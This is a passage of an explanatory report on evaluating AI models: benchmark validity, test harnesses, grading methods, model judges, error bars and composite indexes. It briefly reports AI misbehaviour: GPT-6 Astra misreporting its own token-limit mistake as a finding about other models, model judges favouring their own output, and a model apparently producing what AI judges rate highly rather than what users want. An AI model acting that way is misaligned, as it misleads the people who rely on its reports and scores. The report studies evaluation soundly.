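Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in plain English, and 12.3 per cent took all their questions from whatever sources were easy to get. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

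Convenient test questions can distort a result. For example, students take the American mathematics competition AIME without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on them may still make mistakes with larger numbers, and its score wouldn't show this.

Bean and colleagues take a detailed look at GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of word problems in school arithmetic. Its creators described it as useful for examining models' informal reasoning. A model gets a point if its final answer exactly matches the correct one. It has to understand the text, work out the steps and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a weakness in any of the three. A right answer can also be misleading. Models scored significantly lower on new problems of the same kind, probably because the original problems or close copies had been in their training data.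 Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics problems, but are less satisfied with its use as a test of logical reasoning.

The review itself relied on the kind of judgement it examines. Two people independently reviewed a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each remaining paper had only one main reviewer, so different reviewers would probably have produced somewhat different percentages. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it stops at 2024. It is good evidence that researchers often leave the tested ability vague, but it can't show whether the benchmarks that companies cite today are better or worse.

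A person with a narrow enough purpose can avoid part of this problem. Carlini's personal benchmark has nearly 100 tests taken from earlier conversations with models, and Carlini doesn't care whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or had memorised it. The difference is unimportant to someone who just wants that answer, but it matters to most readers of a published benchmark, who want to predict how the model will do on new questions.

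### Where the comparison with programming languages holds

Programming languages have unknown uses too, so the formula for Q also applies to them. For a language, u might be the value of C or Python for sorting millions of numbers or for checking a credit card number. In Nanz and Furia's study, C had a large speed advantage on tasks like the sorting but little on tasks like the card check.

In both cases the result also depends on the user's skill. Prechelt found that programmers using the same language tended to differ more than the languages did. This report has no equally careful comparison for language models, but users report something similar. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model released in November 2026. The model had some of the highest benchmark scores of any model, yet most of the feedback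 was negative. Mowshowitz finds that it solves extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wanted. In this account, it is very useful to people who can arrange the work so that little is left to its judgement. These are one commentator's impressions and a selection of other people's, so they can't show how common the experience is.

A tester therefore has to decide how skilled a user to imitate. Carlini leaves out the elaborate instructions that some people add to get better answers, because Carlini doesn't write them in everyday use. A researcher who wants to know the most a model can do would include them. The two testers could rank the same models differently without either making a mistake.

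Language models also have a counterpart to the distinction between a language and its implementation, because a tester always measures a model together with a test setup. The setup includes the instructions, the tools the model may use, the limits on time and tokens, and the program that passes information back and forth, which engineers call a harness. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, shows how much the setup can matter.

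*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of allowed actions at each step. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people playing for the first time, and 100 per cent means it finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

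Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with one setup and 100 per cent with another. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, explains the difference in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about an earlier version of the model. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The other setup, called a provider adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, went from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent with the adapter. Runs with the adapter were also about 3.7 times as fast overall, so the setup affected speed as well as quality.

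The setup can also change which model ranks higher. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2 per cent with the standard setup, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model, has Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent and GPT-6.2 at 100. The table doesn't list the setups, but both scores are far above the standard ones and presumably come from runs with an adapter.

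Three tests of an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the benchmark's public games show an even larger effect. The first two scores come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and the third from Zeng and colleagues:

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Official setup in July 2026, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, and long histories summarised | 38.3% |
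| Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program and tests them | 95.35% |

The model's weights were the same in all three. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which accounts for part of the last increase.

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore partly right but overstated. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to 38.3 per cent, while GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 per cent with the same features. The comparison is rough because the two models played different sets of games, but a gap that large suggests that the newer model also mattered a great deal.

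OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products, because customers will get those settings. ARC Prize wants a plain interface that is the same for every company, so that nobody gains from software built around one model. OpenAI's kind of test is more useful to a customer choosing a product, and ARC Prize's is more useful to a researcher comparing models. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels them.

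Two correct implementations of Python, such as CPython and PyPy, should produce the same output and differ mainly in speed and memory use. The test setup can determine whether a language model solves a problem at all, so anyone who reports a model's quality has even more reason to describe the setup than someone who reports the speed of a Python implementation.

### Where the comparison breaks down

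A programming language's rules fix what a program means, so a Python program that gives the right answer today should give it again tomorrow on the same input, unless it uses randomness or depends on something outside itself. A language model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, and a small change of wording can also change the result. One successful run shows that a model can do a task, but estimating how often it will succeed requires several. The low share of statistical tests that Bean and colleagues found in their review is therefore a more serious weakness than it would be in a collection of compiler tests.

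Another difference is that a model does the work itself. When a person writes a web shop in Python, its quality depends on the person's ability, the time available and the language, and researchers have found these effects very hard to separate. A model can write the shop from as little as a paragraph of instructions. A tester who gives several models the same paragraph can attribute much of the difference in the results to the models and their setups.

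A language model can fail in ways that a programming language can't, because it has to fill in whatever the instructions leave out. Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra often does this badly. A compiler translates what is written, so if the program does the wrong thing, the programmer wrote the wrong instructions. Evaluators of models therefore have to judge whether the model interpreted the request correctly, which evaluators of languages never had to do. The comparison with processors fails for the same reason, since a processor carries out exactly the instructions it receives.

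Models are much easier to experiment on than programming languages. An experiment on languages needs people, who are expensive, differ from one another and remember what they have done. A student who has solved a problem in Java can't then solve it in Python as if it were new. A researcher can start a model afresh for every attempt, so the same model can try the same task a hundred times under each of two conditions, with nothing else changed. The comparison of the two ARC-AGI-3 setups is an experiment of this kind, and no equivalent can be run on a human programmer.

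Short tests are also cheap. At Claude Sonnet 5's standard price of $15 per million output tokens, 10,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each cost $150, plus input costs. Stefik and Siebert needed 72 students for about two hours each to compare six languages on six tiny programs. Longer tests can cost far more. ARC Prize spent about $17,000 to $50,000 on each run of GPT-6 Astra, depending on the setup and amount of reasoning. The people who played the games to set the human baseline received $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game completed.

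Adding questions to a test is easy, but it removes only some of the uncertainty about a model's quality. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the score to a tenth, which is a great improvement if the questions resemble the user's work. If they are school arithmetic problems and the user wants help with contracts, the larger test measures the model's arithmetic more precisely but still doesn't measure how well it handles contracts.

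Evaluators of models also have less time than evaluators of programming languages. People still write C and Python decades after those languages appeared, so a careful three-year experiment can still be useful when it is finished. By contrast, ARC Prize's table lists new OpenAI models in July, early September, late September and November 2026.

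## How one answer is graded

Every quality score is built from verdicts on single answers. Evaluators reach these verdicts in five main ways, and many benchmarks combine several of them. The table runs roughly from the most mechanical method to the least:

| Method | What the grader receives | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a known answer | The model's final answer and the correct one | Right or wrong | Reasoning, clarity and useful extra information |
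| Running tests | Code, or a computer system the model has changed | Pass or fail | Readability, design and any fault without a test |
| Checking criteria | An answer and a list of requirements | Requirements met | Anything that isn't on the list |
| Asking people for a preference | A prompt and two answers | The preferred answer | Errors that voters don't notice, and whether either answer is good enough |
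| Asking a model judge | An answer, with a list, a correct answer or a rival answer | A verdict, score or preference | Whatever the judge overlooks or wrongly favours |

### Matching a known answer

Massive Multitask Language Understanding is a multiple-choice benchmark with about 16,000 questions in 57 subjects. One question is how many ways there are to put four distinguishable balls into two indistinguishable boxes, and the choices are (A) 7, (B) 11, (C) 16 and (D) 8. The grader only has to find which letter the model chose and compare it with the correct one, D. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent.

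Even finding the letter in a model's reply can go wrong. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives a short program that takes the first A, B, C or D in the reply, in upper or lower case. This works if the model replies with a single letter, as the prompt encourages. But if the model writes "The answer is D", the program takes the "a" in "answer" and marks a correct reply as wrong. Raschka offers the program only as a simplified illustration, but the same fault in a real benchmark would penalise models for their phrasing.

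When the model answers in its own words, a program can extract the final answer and calculate whether it equals the known one, so that 0.5 matches 1/2. When answers vary more in form, evaluators often use a model to grade them. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis grades HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, by using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to check whether each reply agrees with the known answer.

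Evaluators must also decide how to treat "I don't know". If wrong answers aren't penalized, a model should always guess. In AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge with 3,000 questions, a wrong answer loses points and declining to answer doesn't. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one, and the model has a chance p of being right, a guess earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if p is above one half. A model that declines when it is unsure could rank below one that always guesses on accuracy, but above it on this score.

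Matching a reply to an answer key can't reward anything beyond the expected answer. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, gives the example of a homeowner who moved out of a condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Under the usual US rules, owners can exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly replied that either date would meet this condition, but didn't mention that the owner would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027, so a long delay could be expensive. A grader who only checked for "either date" would have given the reply full marks.

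### Running tests on code

Code can be correct in many forms, so graders run it instead of comparing it with a reference solution. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes one of these tasks, in which the model has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. Hidden tests compare the new code's results with those of NetworkX on many kinds of network. They then time the new code, which has to be at least 5,000 times as fast as NetworkX on average.

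The same method works for office tasks if a program can inspect the result. In AutomationBench-AA, models work in simulated versions of products such as Gmail and Salesforce. Programs check which of the requested changes the model made and whether it broke any guardrail, a condition that was true at the start and had to stay true. A model that completes nine of ten changes gets 90 per cent if it respects every guardrail, and zero if it breaks any.

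Tests can pass faulty code, a false positive, because nobody wrote a test for the fault. They can also fail good code, a false negative, for example by requiring an error message to use exact wording that the instructions never specified. Adding tests reduces false positives but can increase false negatives if the new tests are too specific.

### Checking a list of criteria

For a report or a legal memo, an expert can write a list of requirements, often called a rubric, for a person or model to check one by one. The tax answer above would lose marks over the 2027 deadline only if the expert had thought to include it in the list.

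The final score depends heavily on how evaluators combine the checks. GDP.pdf, another Surge AI benchmark, has 100 tasks about long professional documents and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. Artificial Analysis reports both the average share of criteria met and the share of attempts that meet every criterion. If a model meets each criterion 95 per cent of the time and its failures are independent, it averages 95 per cent on the first measure, but only about 51 per cent of its attempts (0.95¹³) meet all 13 criteria. Someone who will correct a draft anyway may care more about the average, but anyone who wants to send it unread should look at the share of attempts that meet every criterion.

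The model judge for GDP.pdf receives the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the source document. An invented figure therefore lowers the score only if a criterion covers it.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A maintainer looks after an open-source project and decides which proposed changes to merge, or add to its code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on the difference between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer. Models with high scores on earlier coding benchmarks often produced changes that human maintainers wouldn't have accepted.

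Lu and colleagues work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. To measure the qualities that ordinary tests miss, they recruited more than 20 maintainers, who each spent over 40 hours per task writing problems and criteria for their own projects. The criteria cover six questions:

- Does the change solve the problem?
- Does it break anything that worked before?
- Does it pass the project's automatic checks of style and format?
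- Do the model's own tests detect the original fault?
- Does it leave unrelated code alone?
- Does it follow the project's conventions, and can other people read it?

Programs can do much of this grading. For example, the grader checks the model's own tests by running them on the original, faulty code. If the tests pass, they don't detect the fault. A language model judges matters such as readability. It can also adapt the maintainer's tests when a good solution would fail them only because it uses different function names.

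The maintainers mark a criterion as blocking if they would refuse to merge a change that failed it. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Any other change's score is the weighted share of all the criteria, including minor ones, that it meets.

In one task, the model has to write a function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for every warning a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. The output was exactly what the maintainer wanted, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. One of the blocking criteria requires the whole message to go through the function, so Opus scored zero. Another maintainer might have merged the change and fixed it later.

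FrontierCode 2.0, from October 2026, has more blocking criteria and puts more weight on thoroughness. If the prompt describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar place nearby, the model should fix both. Cognition compared the new version with version 1.1:

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
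| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

All five scores fell, and the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points to 28. The stricter criteria can't explain the whole change, because the tasks also became larger, with reference solutions that change 89 per cent more lines of code on average.

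When Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark, it uses tests and another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, to apply criteria that the maintainers wrote in advance. No maintainer reads the models' solutions during the test. The standard may also be higher than in everyday practice. In 80 per cent of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition's reviewers often found subtle faults in the merged versions. Maintainers evidently accept imperfect code, so a score of zero doesn't prove that they would have rejected the model's change.

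Outsiders can't easily check these judgements, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviews benchmarks, rates *FrontierCode 1.1* "Not enough info". Lu and colleagues also describe the accuracy of their grading inconsistently. They first claim an 81 per cent lower rate of false positives than the rival benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, and later 81 per cent fewer errors of both kinds than "other leading benchmarks". The LOG_WARNING example still shows that two programs can pass the same tests and differ in a way that matters to the people who maintain them.

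### Asking people which answer they prefer

On LM Arena, a public website, a user sends one prompt to two models, sees their answers side by side and votes for the better one. Nobody has to define "better". The site turns the votes into a rating R for each model, using a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The number 400 only sets the scale, which comes from the Elo ratings of chess players. If model A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, A should win 1 ÷ 1.56, or 64 per cent of the comparisons:

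| Rating lead | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change how the models compare. Evaluators therefore fix one model's rating and rate the others relative to it. In GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, Artificial Analysis sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600.

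There are two ways to get from votes to ratings. The traditional Elo method updates them after every vote:

winner's gain = K × (1 − the winner's expected share of wins)

The loser loses as many points as the winner gains. With K = 32, the winner gains 16 points if the two models had equal ratings. A favourite with a 400-point lead gains only about 3 points for a win, and an underdog that beats it gains about 29. The final ratings depend slightly on the order of the votes. According to Raschka, LM Arena first used this method, then switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all votes at once, which removes the effect of order and makes it possible to calculate the ratings' uncertainty.

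With only two models, the fit amounts to solving the formula for the rating difference:

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(A's wins ÷ B's wins)

If A wins 64 votes and B wins 36, A leads by 100 points. But 100 votes is a small sample, so A's true share of wins could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 73 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of 32 to 176 points.

A single rating also hides disagreement between users. Suppose half of the voters always prefer model A's brief answers and the other half always prefer model B's detailed ones. Each model wins half of the votes, so they get the same rating, just as they would if nobody could tell them apart. But each voter has a strong reason to choose one model over the other.

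Ratings also can't show whether an answer is good enough, because even the worse of two excellent answers loses. The Remote Labor Index avoids this by having human evaluators compare an AI agent's work on a freelance project, such as a video or an architectural design, with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of projects on which the agent's work was at least as good. A model with a very high preference rating could score near zero on this measure if its rivals were worse. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index first came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent.

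### Model judges and their biases

Asking people to grade answers is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use another language model as the judge. Older automatic methods, such as BLEU, counted the words that an answer shared with a reference text, so they penalised good answers that used synonyms. A model judge can detect when two differently worded sentences mean the same thing. Raschka finds that grading with a model works well when the judge is strong, partly because checking an answer is often easier than writing one.

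Both people and models can favour an answer for the wrong reasons. Raschka warns that voters may choose by style instead of correctness, and that their demographics and choice of prompts affect the ranking. By the formula above, if voters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time, the model that writes longer answers gains 400 × log₁₀(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 70 rating points.

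Evaluators can try to subtract this effect by adding a term for the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry formula and estimating its size from all the votes. Artificial Analysis reports a length-adjusted score for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations graded against lists of criteria. A long reply has more chances to mention something on the list, even if the patient would have preferred a shorter one. But some long answers are better because they include more of what the reader needs, and a correction for length may remove part of that advantage.

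Models may also favour their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in Epoch AI's tests on its own research tasks, described in the last part of this section, models preferred their own output to better work by people. A judge with this bias would raise the scores of its own model, and perhaps those of closely related models that write in a similar way. Artificial Analysis hides the names of the competing models from the judges in some tests, but a judge could still favour a familiar style.

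For AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long business projects, Artificial Analysis also uses panels of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One panel checks the criteria, and another compares pairs of submissions for the quality of their analysis and presentation. The system assigns each verdict to one judge instead of taking a vote, and it balances the assignments overall. A given criterion always goes to the same judge, so that every model faces the same standard on it.

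Suppose each of the three judges picks its own company's model in 60 per cent of evenly matched comparisons, and the other two judges are fair. If one judge graded alone, its company's model would gain 70 points. With the panel, that model wins (60 + 50 + 50) ÷ 3 = 53.3 per cent of the time, which is worth 23 points, about a third as much. All three companies get the same advantage over outsiders, so models from Meta or DeepSeek, which have no judge on the panel, remain at a disadvantage. If all three judges prefer long answers, the panel doesn't reduce that bias at all.

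Other tests use their panels differently. MLCR-AA, a science benchmark, marks an answer correct only if at least two of its three judges do. When two judges agree that an answer is wrong, a majority vote always overrules a biased third judge, whereas picking one judge at random would follow the biased judge a third of the time. But voting is more expensive because it requires two or three times as many verdicts.

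Models may also learn to produce what an AI judge rates highly. Mowshowitz thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at this, and that the result may not be what the user wanted. If this impression is right, scores from AI judges would exaggerate the model's usefulness, and people would have to check its answers to find out.

### Chance and error bars

Even with a perfect grader, a model may score differently the next time, and another set of equally suitable tasks would give yet another score. Evaluators express this uncertainty as a standard error. If a model succeeds on a share p of n independent tasks,

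standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model succeeds on 70 of 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. An error bar usually extends about two standard errors each way, so the model's success rate on tasks of this kind is probably between 61 and 79 per cent. For two models tested on separate sets of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 6.5 points, so a lead of less than 13 points could easily be due to chance.

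Evaluators can reduce the uncertainty in a comparison by giving both models the same tasks, so that neither gets an easier set. Suppose one model solves 70 of 100 tasks and another solves 75. If their results differ on 45 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 6.7 points. If they differ on only nine, it is 3.0, and the five-point lead is stronger evidence that the second model is better, though still not conclusive.

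Running each task several times reduces only part of the uncertainty in a benchmark score. Suppose a model always solves 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, never solves 20, and solves the other 20 half the time. Its score on a single run averages 70 and typically varies by about 2.2 points, which averaging five runs would reduce to 1.0. But a user with different tasks of the same kind also has to allow for the benchmark's choice of tasks, which repetition doesn't change. For that user, five runs reduce the standard error only from 4.6 to 4.1 points, and adding more tasks would help much more.

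Repeated runs are more useful for showing how reliable a model is. The same imaginary model gets three quite different scores, depending on how evaluators treat its five attempts:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| At least one of five attempts succeeds | 79% |
| Average over all attempts | 70% |
| All five attempts succeed | 61% |

Artificial Analysis mostly reports the average, but it uses the strictest rule for AA-AnalystAgent, a test of data analysis. A programmer who can check each attempt and try again might prefer the most lenient rule.

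On FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark of 132 tasks, Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 2.7 points. The standard error of one score could be as high as 4.3 points. Repeated attempts and shared tasks make the comparison somewhat more precise than this suggests, but the lead alone doesn't establish that Opus 5.5 is better. Its 28-point lead over Kimi K3, however, is far too large to be chance. The standard error covers only random variation, so it doesn't include errors from a wrong answer key or a biased judge, which would shift the score by the same amount every time.

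### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI instead had models do its own employees' work and graded the results by hand. In a first round in October 2026, six models each attempted 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

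Graders used the criteria Epoch applies to its employees, and a score of 100 per cent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 per cent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean two-thirds of the work is done. The models may have met the easier criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it.

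The errors show what the missing third can contain. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. It reported this as an important finding about those models rather than as its own mistake. A grader who checked only that the report had a clear main finding might have passed it. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and produced a cluttered chart, although it had many examples to follow.

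In November, Hong reported results for Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's own index of benchmark results, so the index doesn't show this difference.

How much such a small test can show depends on how much the gap between the two models varies from task to task. If there were again 11 tasks and the gap typically varied by 25 points, the standard error of the average gap would be 25 ÷ √11, or about 7.5 points. A 17-point lead would then be fairly good evidence that Fable is better at this kind of work. If the gap varied by 40 points, the standard error would be 12 and the lead could be luck. The absence of any full success is also limited evidence, because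 a model that succeeded on a fifth of such tasks would still fail all 11 about 9 per cent of the time.

The tasks also come from one research organisation, Epoch, which has its own taste in charts and reports. They aren't a random sample even of Epoch's work. Epoch removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and it now partly automates that step. Leaving out work that models can already do lowers their average score, so the scores are a poor measure of how much of Epoch's work AI could take over.

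Which model scores best can depend on the kind of work tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they considered it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. A research institute choosing an assistant would probably learn more from Epoch's 17-point gap, and a chip designer more from GDPx.

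## How many scores become one, and why rankings change

One model scored higher on Epoch's tests and another on GDPx, and a buyer with several such results has to combine them somehow. Evaluators often do this for the buyer by publishing a composite index, a single number calculated from the scores on several benchmarks. They choose which tests to include, how much each one counts and what kind of average to take, and any of these choices can change which model comes first. Computer engineers faced the same problem with speed, where it is simpler because nobody disputes the individual measurements.

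### Averages of running times

Suppose computer X runs a short program in 1 second and a long one in 1,000 seconds, while computer Y takes 10 seconds and 100 seconds:

| | X | Y | Y's time ÷ X's time | X's time ÷ Y's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short program | 1 s | 10 s | 10 | 0.1 |
| Long program | 1,000 s | 100 s | 0.1 | 10 |
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | | | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | | | 1 | 1 |
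| Total time | 1,001 s | 110 s | | |

The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by the number of items. On this average, machine Y takes 5.05 times as long as machine X when X is the baseline, but X takes 5.05 times as long as Y when Y is the baseline. Each manufacturer could therefore advertise its own machine as five times faster without falsifying any measurement.

The geometric mean multiplies the n ratios together and takes the nth root:

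GM = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here it is √(10 × 0.1) = 1 with either baseline, so the machines come out equal. SPEC combines the ratings from its processor tests this way. Church and Alonso take the reason from a textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson. SPEC's rating for each program is the reference machine's time b divided by the tested machine's time. If x and y are the times of two tested machines, then

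GM(b/x) ÷ GM(b/y) = GM(y/x)

The reference times cancel out when buyers compare two new machines by their ratings against a 1978 VAX, so any other reference machine would have given the same result.

However, the geometric mean doesn't show how long anybody will wait. A user who runs each program once waits 1,001 seconds with X and 110 with Y, so Y is about nine times as fast. If the user runs the short program n times for every run of the long one, X takes n + 1,000 seconds and Y takes 10n + 100. The two are equal only when n is 100, so the geometric mean's tie is correct only for that mix of work. Y is faster when n is smaller, and X is faster when n is larger.

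Halving either program's time also improves the geometric mean by the same factor, although it saves half a second on X's short program and more than eight minutes on its long one. Engineers disagreed about such choices for years. In 2004 John Mashey, one of SPEC's founders, published an article called "War of the benchmark means: time for a truce".

### Averages of quality scores

The choice of average can change quality rankings too. Suppose one model solves 90 per cent of the tasks in one test and 10 per cent in another, while a second model solves 45 per cent in both. The first model has the higher arithmetic mean, at 50 per cent to 45, but the second has the higher geometric mean, at 45 per cent to 30.

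The better average depends on how the model is used. If a user brings the two kinds of task separately and equally often, the arithmetic mean gives the share of tasks the model will solve. If every job has one step of each kind and both must succeed, the chance of success is the product of the two rates, assuming the steps succeed or fail independently. That is 9 per cent for the first model and about 20 per cent for the second, so the second ranks higher, as it does under the geometric mean.

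A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are. Researchers in information retrieval, who study search engines, have dealt with this by adding a small number to each score before averaging and subtracting it from the result. Church and Alonso point out that this number is arbitrary. With scores of 0.9 and 0, adding 0.01 gives an average of about 0.085, while adding 0.0001 gives about 0.009. The problem is worse when averaging scores on single questions, where zeros are common, than when averaging scores on whole tests.

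Another problem affects whole tests as well. With running times, it makes no difference whether an evaluator averages times or speeds, because one is the inverse of the other and the geometric mean ranks the machines in the same order. Success rates and error rates aren't related in this way:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of success rates | Geometric mean of error rates |
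|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 50% | 74% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Model B | 96% | 52% | 74% | 70.7% | 13.9% |

The models tie on the arithmetic mean. B is slightly better by the geometric mean of successes, but A is clearly better by the geometric mean of errors, because it makes half as many errors on the first test. Someone who has to correct every error might prefer the last column, but neither calculation is the obvious choice. The geometric mean therefore doesn't rank quality as clearly as it ranks speed.

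Mashey criticised the averages on SuperGLUE, the eight language tasks that split evenly between people and machines. Its leaderboard took the arithmetic mean of scores in different units, even though a point in one unit isn't equivalent to a point in another. Some scores were accuracy, the share of correct answers, and others were F1, which combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of the true cases it finds.

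On average, machines scored higher than people. Mashey noticed that one task made the human scores vary much more than the machine scores, and repeated the calculation without that task. People then scored higher. With eight tasks, an average lead of one point is a total lead of eight points, so a single task with a difference of more than eight points can account for the whole lead.

Church and Alonso tried a different average. They divided each machine score by the human score on the same task, which removes the units, and took the geometric mean of the ratios. The result was above 1 with the outlying task and below 1 without it, so even this better average didn't make the conclusion more robust. The task should be removed if the human score was low because the answer key was poor. But if people really are worse at that kind of task, removing it hides a real advantage of the machines. Evaluators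 have to look at the questions to find out, and Church and Alonso want them to do this more.

### The weights in one widely used index

Artificial Analysis, the testing company whose speed and cost figures appear above, combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 in October, with these weights and leaders:

| Category | Test | Weight | Best result at launch |
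|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long business projects) | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, rating 1,812 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | Muse Wonder Full, 33% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real projects) | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work by typed commands) | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
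| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard questions (physics) | 10% | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (facts, and not guessing) | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 on the test's own scale |
| General | HLE-Diamond (very hard questions) | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

Six different models lead at least one test. The index is an arithmetic mean with these weights, and each category counts for 25 per cent. Equal weights suit only a user for whom science matters as much as coding. Artificial Analysis has also changed the category weights, which were 34, 24, 24 and 18 per cent in June 2026.

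How much a test affects the ranking depends on both its weight and the spread of its scores. If every model scored 60 on a test, the test would have no effect, whatever its weight. AA-Briefcase rates models by comparing them with each other, and Artificial Analysis chose how widely to spread the resulting scores. According to its methodology, it subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 rating points therefore adds 5 points out of 100 on the test and 0.75 points on the index. If the company had divided by 1,000, the same lead would have added 1.5 points to the index, as if the test had twice its weight.

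An overall score can hide large differences between categories. Raschka (2026) calculates category scores for models in an online gallery of model designs. Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category, with an overall score of 26. That overall score would lead a user who wants help with business documents to underestimate the model and a scientist to overestimate it.

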